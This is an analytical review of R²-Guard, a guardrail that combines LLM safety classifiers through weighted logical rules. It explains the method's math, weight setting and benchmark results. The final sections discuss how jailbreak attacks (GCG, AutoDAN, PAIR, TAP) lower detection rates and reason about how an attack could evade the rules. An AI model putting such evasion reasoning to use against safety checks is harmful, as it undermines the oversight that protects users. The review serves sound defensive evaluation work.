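# R²-Guard: a language-model guardrail that combines safety classifiers with probabilistic logic

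## What a guardrail decides and what R²-Guard adds

R²-Guard is a guardrail for large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. A guardrail is a separate system that checks a language model's input or output and can trigger a block. R²-Guard uses existing classifiers, called detectors, to score a text in categories such as self-harm or violence. A layer of weighted logical rules then combines the scores into one probability that the text is unsafe. Mintong Kang and Bo Li, both then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, introduced the system in *R²-Guard* (2024), a preprint dated 8 July 2024. They presented a fuller version, *R2-Guard* (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICLR on 24 April 2025. The ICLR version uses more detectors and prints the complete list of rules.

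### Where a guardrail sits

Developers can try to make a model safe during training, usually by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. Kang and Li object that this takes a lot of computing and human labour and acts only on what the model writes. A guardrail instead works while people are using the system. It can check the user's message as well as the model's answer, and it leaves the model unchanged.

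OpenAI's moderation service is a typical example. A developer can request moderation scores together with a generated answer, and the service returns one result for the input and another for the output. The model still generates its answer, so OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing the answer to anyone. The developer's program then decides what to do. The options OpenAI lists are filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer and taking action against the account. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also warns that a polite refusal can trigger a flag, so a program that blocks every flagged output will sometimes block a safe answer.

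The guardrail is a function *f* that takes a text *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that *x* is unsafe. The builder picks a threshold *t*, and the system acts whenever *f(x)* is greater than *t*. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but also stops more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a homework helper for children and a drafting tool for crime novelists could use the same *f* with very different thresholds.

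### Good ranking and good blocking are different things

Most published comparisons of guardrails report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than results at a fixed threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it measures how well the scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones.

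Suppose two guardrails score the same four texts:

| Text | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe text 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Safe text 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Safe text 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Guardrail A scores both unsafe texts above both safe ones, so its AUPRC is 1, the best possible value, but it blocks nothing at a threshold of 0.5. At the same threshold, Guardrail B blocks both unsafe texts and one safe text. Its AUPRC is lower because it scores that safe text, at 0.70, above one of the unsafe texts. Its precision is 1 when it flags only the top unsafe text, but falls to 2/3 when it flags both. Averaging the two gives an AUPRC of about 0.83.

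Guardrail A's owner could fix the problem by moving the threshold to 0.25, but finding that number requires labelled examples from the traffic the guardrail will see. AUPRC doesn't help to find it, because for a given dataset it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were halved. AUPRC also depends on the mix of texts. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the share of unsafe texts in the dataset, so an AUPRC of 0.8 can mean quite different things on different datasets.

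Kang and Li use AUPRC on six general datasets and a fixed threshold of 0.5 for their tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get a harmful request past a model's or guardrail's safeguards. A builder who wants to use 0.5 in practice needs to know whether the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about eight in ten texts with a score of 0.8 are unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used twelve public benchmarks to examine the calibration of nine open guardrail models, including Llama Guard and Aegis, two of the detectors that R²-Guard uses. They conclude that current models have real limitations in calibration, and they want developers to report it for each new model they release.

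### Three complaints about the guardrails of 2024

Kang and Li argue that the guardrails of the time had three weaknesses because they learned only from annotated examples and treated each category separately.

The first is a shortage of training data for rare categories that are closely related to common ones. A detector may have been trained on many texts about self-harm but very few that give instructions for it. Kang and Li illustrate their system with a short passage about a woman who, after a drunken night with a man, wants to injure herself to numb her distress. The passage scores 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm intent and 0.45 for sexual content. Any statement of intent to self-harm should also count as self-harm, so the intent score should never be higher than the self-harm score. It is higher here because nothing ties the two scores together. All three scores are below 0.5,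 as is the overall score of 0.48, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would let the passage through. R²-Guard's rules raise the overall score to 0.63.

Kang and Li's second complaint about existing guardrails is that they are vulnerable to jailbreaks. They argue that rules make an attack harder because the altered prompt must lower the unsafe score and also keep the category scores consistent with one another. This seems only partly right, because an attack that brings every category score near zero breaks none of the rules. The rules should help most when an attack lowers some scores and leaves others high.

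Finally, existing guardrails need retraining whenever the categories change, whereas R²-Guard needs only a new detector and some new rules. For example, OpenAI says its service now also scores "illicit" and "illicit/violent" content, neither of which appears in R²-Guard's published rules. Adding these categories would take only three rules, two that lead to "unsafe" and one that places the violent category inside the general one, because OpenAI has already trained a classifier on them. If no existing detector covers a category, someone still has to train one.

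### Choosing the detectors

The first step in building R²-Guard is choosing the detectors. Kang and Li used three in the preprint: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5, a small model that detects toxic messages in chatbot conversations. The ICLR version adds Google's Perspective and NVIDIA's Aegis. Aegis has a "defensive" and a "permissive" variant, and Kang and Li do not specify in the paper which one supplies the scores.

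Kang and Li say they chose these five because they perform well. Perspective is an odd choice on those grounds, since Microsoft's Azure service, which they left out, beat it on average in their own comparison. Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for research that used the service as a measuring instrument. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the published five-detector system exactly, and any new version would need to omit or replace Perspective to keep working.

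### Writing the rules

The next step is to write down how the categories relate to the verdict and to each other. A direct rule runs from a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". An indirect rule runs between categories, as in "self-harm intent implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight, and a larger weight makes violations of the rule less probable. The published list has 35 direct and 17 indirect rules:

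| Detector | Direct rules | Indirect rules | Example of an indirect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11 | 7 | sexual content about minors implies sexual content |
| LlamaGuard | 6 | 2 | guns and illegal weapons implies violence and hate |
| Perspective | 6 | 3 | severe toxicity implies toxicity |
| Aegis | 12 | 5 | criminal planning or confessions implies violence |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0 | 0 | none |

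No rule in the list connects two detectors. For instance, OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and Aegis each have a self-harm category, but no rule raises belief in the others when one scores high. Each category has its own rule linking it directly to "unsafe".

The direct rules amount to a content policy. "Profanity implies unsafe" appears twice, once for Perspective and once for Aegis, and a company whose customers swear when they complain about faulty products may well want to delete both.

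The indirect rules vary in quality. Eight place a narrower category inside a broader one and are close to true by definition. Seven others are generalisations with obvious exceptions. For example, in Perspective, profanity implies insult, although people often swear without insulting anybody. In Aegis, criminal planning implies both threat and violence, which does not fit someone planning tax fraud.

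In the remaining two rules, one category excludes another. For OpenAI's service, self-harm intent implies *not* self-harm instructions, and for LlamaGuard, self-harm implies *not* sexual content. Both rules work in either direction, since "A implies not B" is logically the same as "B implies not A".

These two rules probably do not hold for real texts. OpenAI's intent category covers people who say that they are harming themselves or mean to. Its instructions category, as OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* defines it, covers content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions or advice on it. A message that states an intent and asks for instructions is a borderline case, because asking for instructions is not the same as giving them. A message that announces a plan and urges a friend to join in meets both definitions. Counterexamples to the rule about sexual content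 are even easier to find. Kang and Li's illustration, the passage about the woman after a drunken night, mixes self-harm with sexual content. A message from a survivor of sexual abuse who injures herself might also mix the two.

A wrong exclusion rule does limited damage, because the rules are weighted and a violation makes a combination of categories less probable without ruling it out. Both categories in each pair also imply "unsafe" through their own direct rules. A wrong exclusion therefore somewhat lowers the final probability of "unsafe" for texts that raise concern in both categories. A builder could reasonably drop both exclusion rules and check on labelled data whether results get worse.

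Kang and Li acknowledge that people must write all of this by hand. They also note that the method cannot handle rules about time, which would exclude, for example, a rule about the order of messages in a conversation.

### The origin of the idea, and a missing detail

Bo Li had worked on combining classifiers with logical rules for several years before R²-Guard, mostly for images. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gürel, Qi, Li and colleagues tried to protect a road-sign classifier from manipulated images. They added weaker models that recognise shapes and contents, and linked them to the main classifier with rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal". If the main classifier detects a stop sign but the shape model detects no octagon, the conflict counts as evidence against the stop sign.

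*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to probabilistic circuits, which split a large probability calculation into smaller parts. R²-Guard also uses these circuits. In the paper's example, an attacker causes the main model to give a stop sign probability 0.9 when the picture shows a speed-limit sign, while the octagon model correctly gives 0. A rule weight of 3 lowers the 0.9 to about 0.31 (our calculation from the paper's formula).

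Moving the idea from road signs to text affects both the rules and the theory. The stop-sign rule runs from the verdict to a feature, so a missing feature can correct a false alarm. All 35 of R²-Guard's direct rules run the other way, from a category to "unsafe", and none gives a reason to lower the score of a harmless text that the detectors have overrated. Gürel and colleagues prove that their system is more robust than the main classifier alone, but the proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer. That is easier to believe of a sign classifier and a separate shape detector than of several text classifiers that all read the same jailbroken prompt.

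The road-sign systems also have a clearly identified main model, which supplies the first estimate for the verdict itself. R²-Guard likewise needs an initial overall score, the probability of "unsafe" before any rule applies (0.48 in the example of the woman's passage). Kang and Li attribute this score to the detectors as a group, and neither version of the paper names the one that produces it. ToxicChat-T5 is a plausible candidate because it judges toxicity as a whole and has no rule in the published list. Under the paper's equations, a category score that appears in no rule has no effect on the result (our calculation), so ToxicChat-T5 would contribute nothing if its score were only a category score. The highest category score is another possibility. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to look for the answer in Kang and Li's code, for which the preprint gives a public address.

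## Turning category scores and written rules into one probability

In its basic form, R²-Guard's rule layer is a Markov logic network (Richardson and Domingos, 2006). It assigns a probability to each combination of true and false statements, based on the category scores, the initial overall score and the weights of the rules the combination satisfies.

### Scoring every possible world

A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every category and to "unsafe". Two categories and the verdict make eight worlds. The 35 categories in the published rules make 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Equation 1 in Kang and Li's paper gives each world μ a value *F*:

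*F*(μ) = ∏ᵢ (pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)) × exp(Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ(μ))

The first part comes from the detectors. Each statement *i*, such as "this text is about self-harm", has a probability pᵢ, and μᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in that world and 0 if false, so the product contains pᵢ for every true statement and 1 − pᵢ for every false one. The second part comes from the rules. Rule *j* has weight wⱼ, and sⱼ(μ) is 1 if the world satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A world breaks the rule "A implies B" only when A is true and B is false.

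Equation 2 turns these values into the verdict:

P(unsafe) = (sum of *F* over the worlds where "unsafe" is true) ÷ (sum of *F* over all worlds)

If two worlds differ only in whether they satisfy a rule of weight *w*, the one that satisfies it is e^*w* times as probable as the one that breaks it, so a weight of 5 means a factor of about 148. Richardson and Domingos warn that worlds rarely differ on just one rule, because changing whether one statement is true usually affects several rules at once.

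### An example with two categories

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for self-harm intent and 0.3 for self-harm, with an initial overall score of 0.5. There are three rules, each with weight 5: intent implies unsafe, self-harm implies unsafe, and intent implies self-harm. The eight worlds then look like this (our calculation):

| Intent | Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of the detectors' probabilities | Rules satisfied | Share of the total |
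|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 0.21 | 3 | 36.7% |
| false | false | true | 0.21 | 3 | 36.7% |
| false | true | false | 0.09 | 2 | 0.1% |
| false | true | true | 0.09 | 3 | 15.7% |
| true | false | false | 0.14 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| true | false | true | 0.14 | 2 | 0.2% |
| true | true | false | 0.06 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| true | true | true | 0.06 | 3 | 10.5% |

The worlds where "unsafe" is true make up 63% of the total, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.63. The max ensemble, the baseline that takes the highest category score, would return 0.4.

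Without the third rule, the answer would be 0.70. That rule links intent to self-harm, and it makes the text look safer because an implication works in both directions. It raises the probability of self-harm when intent is likely, but it also lowers the probability of intent when self-harm is unlikely. On its own, the rule raises self-harm from 0.30 to 0.42 and lowers intent from 0.40 to 0.17. The probability that neither is true rises from 0.42 to 0.58, which lowers the estimated probability that the text is unsafe.

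### What the rules do to the odds

With large weights the whole calculation shrinks to one line (our calculation). Only worlds that break no rule keep a noticeable share. If "unsafe" is true, every direct rule holds automatically, and the remaining worlds are those that satisfy the indirect rules. If "unsafe" is false, any true category would break its direct rule, so the only world left is the one where no category is true. Dividing the first total by the second gives

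final odds = initial odds × P(indirect rules hold) ÷ P(no category is true)

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and both probabilities on the right treat the category scores as independent. In the example, the initial odds are 1, the indirect rule holds with probability 0.72, and neither category is true with probability 0.42. The final odds are 1.71, which is again a probability of 0.63.

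Direct rules raise the result because they introduce the division by P(no category is true), while indirect rules lower it by multiplying it by a probability. The published indirect rules all hold when no category is true, so they can't lower the result below the initial overall score, whatever positive weights are used.

The formula also casts doubt on Kang and Li's claim that a jailbreak must keep the category scores consistent as well as low. Suppose intent and self-harm both score 0.9 and the initial overall score is still 0.5. With the same three rules, the result is 0.99. If an attack lowers only the self-harm score, to 0.1, the scores become inconsistent and the result falls to 0.68. Without the indirect rule, it would fall only to 0.91 (our calculation). So the inconsistency helps the attacker here, and most of the remaining protection comes from the direct rule for intent. Kang and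 Li still found that indirect rules improved the ranking of texts, which can happen if the rules lower the scores of safe texts more than those of unsafe ones.

### Many weak scores can add up to a strong one

Because every category has a direct rule, many low scores can produce a high overall probability. Suppose all 35 categories and the initial overall score are 0.10. The max ensemble returns 0.10. Under the large-weight formula, the probability that no category is true is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025, and the direct rules alone give an overall probability of about 0.82. Adding the 17 indirect rules lowers it to about 0.56 (our calculation), which still exceeds a flagging threshold of 0.5.

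Detectors that score benign text near zero avoid this problem. If all the scores are 0.01, the direct rules raise the result only to about 0.014. A builder should check how each detector scores benign text before connecting it. A detector that scores such text around 0.1 can cause false alarms here even if it ranks texts well on its own.

Many of the 35 scores overlap, which makes it less reasonable to accumulate them as if they were separate pieces of evidence. If OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and Aegis each score a text 0.3 for self-harm and the initial overall score is 0.5, the three direct rules produce 0.74, compared with 0.59 for one detector alone (our calculation). All three detectors may be reacting to the same ambiguous sentence.

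In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) study systems that combine neural networks with logic. They prove that a model that treats concepts as independent can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. For example, it may be clear that a text is either hate or harassment, but not which. Two independent scores of 0.5 would leave a 25% chance that the text is neither.

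*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that independence is a modelling choice, and that Markov logic lets concepts depend directly on one another. R²-Guard's indirect rules do this only within each detector. Adding rules between detectors would not easily fix this. If two-way rules forced the three self-harm categories to agree, the 0.74 would drop to 0.52 (our calculation), below the result from a single detector.

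### Working through one group at a time

Each new category doubles the number of possible worlds, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, explains that exact probability calculations are hard in almost all probabilistic models, and that probabilistic circuits keep them manageable by restricting the model's structure. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) defines a circuit as a graph in which input nodes hold distributions over single variables, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages of theirs. The calculation is exact and efficient if the inputs to each product node share no variables and the inputs to each sum node all cover the same variables.

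Kang and Li's Algorithm 1 applies this idea in four steps:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each category and a link for each indirect rule.
2. Divide it by spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups with few links between them. The builder chooses the number of groups.
3. Apply Equations 1 and 2 to the first group's categories together with "unsafe".
4. Use the result as the initial overall score for the next group, and continue until the last group gives the final answer.

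In the example above, the self-harm group gives 0.63. Suppose the text also scores 0.2 for sexual content, which forms a group of its own with one direct rule of weight 5. Processing this second group with 0.63 as the starting value gives 0.68, the same result as using the full network with all 16 worlds (our calculation).

By our calculation, the two methods agree whenever no indirect rule crosses from one group to another. Each group multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a factor that depends only on its own scores and rules, and the full network's sums split into the same factors. The groups can be processed in any order, but the program must carry the updated score from each group to the next. Restarting each group from the detectors' overall score would discard the results of every group except the last.

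If the clustering separates two linked categories, no group contains both sides of the rule between them, and the circuit's answer can differ from the full network's. This may be why the full network gives 0.63 and the circuit 0.65 in Kang and Li's example, the passage about the woman after a drunken night. Under the published rules, the categories fall into 19 unconnected groups of at most four, so no linked categories need to be separated, and the circuit has to consider 168 small worlds instead of 69 billion (our calculation). In general, the number of worlds falls from 2^*n* for *n* statements to a sum of much smaller powers of two, one for each group.

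In the earlier COLEP, Kang and colleagues ran several circuits side by side and averaged their outputs, giving more weight to circuits that had been more accurate. An average stays between the lowest and highest outputs, whereas R²-Guard's sequence lets each group add to the one before.

Kang and Li report that reasoning takes 0.0062 seconds per text with the circuit and 0.1123 seconds with the full network. These timings are probably older than the final rule set, because they also appear in the preprint, and the AUPRC printed beside them, 0.869, matches the preprint's average rather than the final version's 0.882. Listing 69 billion worlds in 0.1123 seconds would also mean processing more than 600 billion worlds a second on Kang and Li's single graphics card. The preprint's smaller set of detectors would need only about 262,000 worlds if its categories were the same as in the published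 rules (our calculation).

The detectors account for most of the running time. LlamaGuard alone takes 1.34 seconds per text, and the complete system, including the circuit, takes 1.35. A lighter version that uses OpenAI's service, ToxicChat-T5 and the toxicity classifier Detoxify takes about 0.4 seconds.

### Setting the weights

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every rule the same fixed weight. The other two options are to learn them from labelled texts or from simulated scores. Both methods adjust the weights to bring R²-Guard's output as close as possible to the labels, and neither changes the detectors. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that training neural networks through logical rules can make them overconfident if the training treats their outputs as independent. This proof would become relevant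 if a builder retrained the detectors together with the rules.

Learning from simulated scores requires no texts. Kang and Li draw each category score at random between 0 and 1 and discard samples that clearly contradict an indirect rule, such as a sample that scores above 0.5 for self-harm instructions but below 0.5 for self-harm. They label a sample unsafe if any category score is above 0.5.

That label always matches the max ensemble's verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The simulation therefore trains R²-Guard to imitate the baseline it is meant to beat, and it contains no information about which categories matter more in real conversations. If all 35 scores are drawn at once, almost every label will be "unsafe", because all the scores will be below 0.5 only about once in 34 billion samples, and still less than once in 400 million after the discards (our calculation). Anyone rebuilding the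 method would need to simulate small groups of categories or create safe examples on purpose.

Simulated learning nevertheless works about as well as a large fixed weight. On the OpenAI moderation dataset, one of the six general test sets, Kang and Li obtained these results with the circuit:

| Weight of every rule | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.925 |
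| 1000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated scores | 0.927 |

The learned weights averaged 5.57, with a standard deviation of 0.82. At that average, breaking a rule makes a world about 260 times less probable, which helps explain why larger weights change little. A fixed weight of 10 is a sensible starting point and avoids the need for the simulation. For very large weights, a program should subtract the weights of broken rules instead of adding those of satisfied ones. Both methods give the same probabilities, but adding would put thousands in the exponent and overflow ordinary computer arithmetic.

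Kang and Li do not say where the initial overall score comes from, but the row for weight 0 suggests a possible source. With no weight on any rule, Equation 2 returns the initial score unchanged, so that score's own AUPRC must be 0.854 (our calculation). In the paper's main comparison, none of the individual detectors has that value on this dataset, and the max ensemble of all five has 0.863. A max ensemble of only OpenAI's service and LlamaGuard does score 0.854 in another of the paper's tests, apparently on the same dataset. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the initial overall score may be the highest category score from some of the detectors. If so, the highest score counts twice, once as the initial score and once through its direct rule, and a single category score of 0.39 would be enough to take the result past 0.5 (our calculation).

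Kang and Li tested learning from labelled data on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, the two datasets that come with training examples. In the final paper, both kinds of learning beat a fixed weight of 1, and learning from labelled data did best. The preprint had described the two kinds as about equal. However, a fixed weight of 1 is a weak baseline, because the OpenAI results keep improving until the weight reaches about 10. The comparison doesn't show whether learning from labelled data would beat a fixed weight of 10.

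On BeaverTails, the weights learned from labelled data tended to be larger for rules between more strongly correlated categories, with a correlation of 0.801 across rules for five categories. For builders who know their content well but have few labels, Richardson and Domingos suggest writing down how often each rule should hold, treating those figures as observed frequencies, and learning the weights from them.

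## Testing the guardrail and reading the results

Kang and Li tested how well R²-Guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones and how many jailbreak prompts it flags. No other group appears to have published a test of it, so nearly all the evidence comes from these experiments. Later papers mention R²-Guard without running it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists it in a survey of jailbreak guardrails but leaves it out of the benchmark. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) cites it as related work and compares its own system with other kinds of methods.

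### The main comparison

The ranking test covers six datasets and eleven baselines. Five of the datasets already existed, among them ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look dangerous. Kang and Li wrote the sixth, TwinSafety, themselves. These are the AUPRC results for R²-Guard with the circuit and for five of the baselines:

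| Dataset | LlamaGuard | ToxicChat-T5 | Aegis-Permissive | Max ensemble | Logic tensor networks | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.698 | 0.885 | 0.762 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.765 | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.801 | 0.825 |
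| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.682 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.882 |

The other six baselines average between 0.587 (Detoxify) and 0.829 (Aegis-Defensive). One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averages 0.745. Kang and Li gave it three worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step.

R²-Guard has the highest score on every dataset. The max ensemble is the fairest comparison because it uses the same five detectors and differs only in how it combines their scores. R²-Guard scores 0.049 higher on average, which is the best available estimate of what the rule layer adds. Its lead over LlamaGuard is more than twice as large, but that lead also includes the benefit of four more detectors.

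The max ensemble is still a crude way to combine scores, since one detector that scores harmless texts too high can determine the result alone. A harder test would be to compare R²-Guard with a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, trained on the same 35 category scores. Kang and Li did not include one, so their results don't show whether the logic is better than an ordinary learned combination.

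Logic tensor networks also use logical rules, but they approximate "and" by multiplying scores and "or" by adding them. R²-Guard outperformed them, which Kang and Li take as support for exact probabilistic reasoning. However, Kang and Li do not specify which detectors and rules they gave the logic tensor network, so the difference is hard to interpret.

A builder could also use only the single detector that works best on their traffic. Choosing the best of R²-Guard's own detectors separately for each dataset would give an average of 0.855 (our calculation), which reduces R²-Guard's lead to 0.027. This comparison favors the single detectors, because the choice uses the test results. The margins are also small enough for random variation to matter. Kang and Li averaged three runs but published no spread or confidence intervals.

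The comparison became stricter in the later version of the paper. Kang and Li had eight baselines in the preprint, and later added the two Aegis variants and logic tensor networks. They also replaced the small Llama 2 model behind the step-by-step baseline with GPT-4o. R²-Guard improved from 0.869 to 0.882 with its two extra detectors, but its lead over the best single detector fell from 0.093 to 0.051, mainly because Aegis is much stronger than any baseline in the preprint.

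Adding more detectors does not always help much. In a separate test, apparently on the OpenAI moderation data, Kang and Li tried all seven combinations of OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and Perspective. The rules beat the max ensemble every time, by 0.010 for Perspective alone and by 0.071 for LlamaGuard with Perspective. All three detectors together scored 0.924, close to the full system's 0.927. The lighter version with Detoxify scored 0.918 on the OpenAI data and 0.900 on ToxicChat, but only 0.872 on XSTest, where the full system scored 0.916. A builder who can't run the slower detectors therefore loses the most performance on safe prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them.

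Kang and Li also tested whether the system can handle new categories. They added detectors for hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, along with the matching rules, without retraining anything. They report high AUPRC for each category once its detector was added. The test supports the claim that the rule layer is easy to extend, but all four categories already had good detectors.

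### TwinSafety

TwinSafety consists of pairs of texts that share most of their words but differ in whether they are safe. In the safe text of one pair, Sarah kills two birds with one stone by listening to lectures while jogging. In the unsafe text, she kills a bird with a stone for fun. Other pairs rely on double meanings, requests that are harmless inside a video game, or long, responsible passages that end with a harmful conclusion.

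The design makes it hard for a detector to succeed by reacting to alarming words. Half of the texts are unsafe, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.5. OpenAI's service and ToxicChat-T5 both reach only 0.607. But some labels are debatable. One text labeled unsafe says that adults can take drugs because they control themselves well, which many services would treat as a permissible opinion. A builder should therefore read the pairs before treating a high score as a goal.

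TwinSafety accounts for almost half of R²-Guard's average gain over the max ensemble. The gain is 0.138 there and averages 0.031 on the other five datasets (our calculation). Aegis-Permissive alone scores 0.773 on TwinSafety, so R²-Guard's 0.780 is barely better than one of the detectors it probably contains. The max ensemble does much worse than Aegis because the weaker detectors' high scores override it. On this dataset, the rules mostly prevent that loss and add little to the best detector's score.

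### Where the headline percentages come from

The abstract of the final paper says that R²-Guard surpasses LlamaGuard by 30.4% on ToxicChat and by 59.5% against jailbreaks. Both figures are relative gains, meaning the increase divided by LlamaGuard's own score:

| Test | LlamaGuard | R²-Guard | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Relative gain over the max ensemble (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
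| ToxicChat, AUPRC | 0.698 | 0.910 | 0.212 | 30.4% | 2.6% |
| Jailbreaks, detection rate | 0.619 | 0.987 | 0.368 | 59.5% | 32.1% |

Most of the ToxicChat gain comes from the choice of detectors. ToxicChat-T5, a detector from the dataset's creators, scores 0.885 on it without any rules.

The conference's web page for the paper has an older abstract with different figures, in which Kang and Li report gains over LlamaGuard of 12.6% on the standard datasets and 59.9% against jailbreaks. The 12.6% matches the preprint's average of 0.869, and the 59.9% matches a jailbreak average that includes two more attacks. It is better to quote any percentage for R²-Guard together with the two scores behind it.

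LlamaGuard is also a weak baseline by later standards. Kang and Li cite its first version, from 2023. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares guardrails by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on texts that test compliance with the EU's AI Act. The first LlamaGuard averages 0.130 and the second 0.478. Those texts cover topics outside LlamaGuard's original categories, so the gap on ordinary harmful content may be smaller.

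### Which rules produce the gain

To separate the effects of the two kinds of rule, Kang and Li ran the circuit with each kind alone and with both:

| Version | OpenAI moderation | TwinSafety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max ensemble, no rules | 0.863 | 0.642 | 0.833 |
| Direct rules only | 0.898 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Indirect rules only | 0.275 | 0.534 | 0.436 |
| Both | 0.927 | 0.780 | 0.882 |

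Direct rules alone raise the average by only 0.008, and they slightly lower the result on ToxicChat, XSTest and BeaverTails. Adding the indirect rules raises it by another 0.041. Kang and Li describe these gains as 0.8% and 4.9%, but the first is an absolute difference in percentage points and the second is a relative gain, equal to 4.1 percentage points.

Indirect rules can only lower the result of the direct ones, so they must be lowering it more for safe texts than for unsafe ones. This is plausible when a detector reports a narrow category, such as severe toxicity, without the broader one that should accompany it, since the mismatch may indicate a false alarm. Kang and Li did not test this explanation. They switched all 17 indirect rules on or off together, so we can't tell from their results whether the doubtful rules, such as the two exclusions, help or do harm.

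The results for indirect rules alone contradict the paper's equations. No indirect rule mentions "unsafe", so by our calculation these rules multiply the top and bottom of Equation 2 by the same factor and leave the initial overall score unchanged. On the OpenAI data they should therefore give 0.854, the same as zero weights, but the published figure is 0.275. Kang and Li explain that indirect rules have no connection to the verdict, which would account for a lack of improvement but not for such a large drop.

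Kang and Li's results for indirect rules alone look like random ordering. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe, so random scores would give about 0.44 on the full set. Kang and Li report 0.429. On TwinSafety, they report 0.534, where random scores would give about 0.5. Perhaps this run replaced the initial overall score with a constant, but Kang and Li's paper doesn't confirm this. Until someone explains these figures, we can't tell from them what indirect rules do.

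### The jailbreak test

For the jailbreak test, Kang and Li used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and four attack methods, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. They measured the unsafety detection rate, the share of prompts that each guardrail scores above 0.5. They used GCG to produce five strings to append to the requests. Four came from attacks on other models, including LlamaGuard, and they tailored the fifth to R²-Guard.

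| Attack | R²-Guard | Max ensemble | Aegis-Permissive | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.932 |
| GCG, four strings from other models | 1.000 | 0.688–0.812 | 0.808–0.854 | 0.823–0.887 |
| GCG, tailored to R²-Guard | 0.973 | 0.656 | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| AutoDAN | 0.945 | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.802 |
| PAIR | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| TAP | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.298 | 0.202 |

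Kang and Li label the results without an attack "Benign", but the prompts are harmful requests in their original wording. A score of 1.000 is therefore a perfect result and does not mean that R²-Guard flags every safe text.

R²-Guard does very well against GCG and AutoDAN but misses about four in ten PAIR prompts and more than six in ten TAP prompts. Kang and Li attribute these misses to the way PAIR and TAP rewrite requests, which can make them less harmful. In their example, a request about grabbing a gun becomes one about a water gun, which would be correct to let through. They do not report how many of the missed prompts had become harmless, so the real failure rate could be anywhere from zero to the full miss rate.

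The PAIR results also probably contain a mistake. Kang and Li write that R²-Guard's detection rate under PAIR and TAP remains much higher than that of the other models, but in their own table Aegis-Permissive and logic tensor networks both clearly beat it on PAIR, with 0.833 and 0.848. These scores are identical to the same systems' averages over the other six attacks in another table, so someone may have copied the averages into the wrong column. The claim about R²-Guard's much higher detection rate dates from the preprint, whose table included neither system, and even there R²-Guard led the max ensemble on PAIR by only 0.026. If the two scores are correct, R²-Guard is not the most robust system against PAIR. If they are copying errors, nobody outside the project knows how the two systems perform on PAIR, and their overall averages are wrong too.

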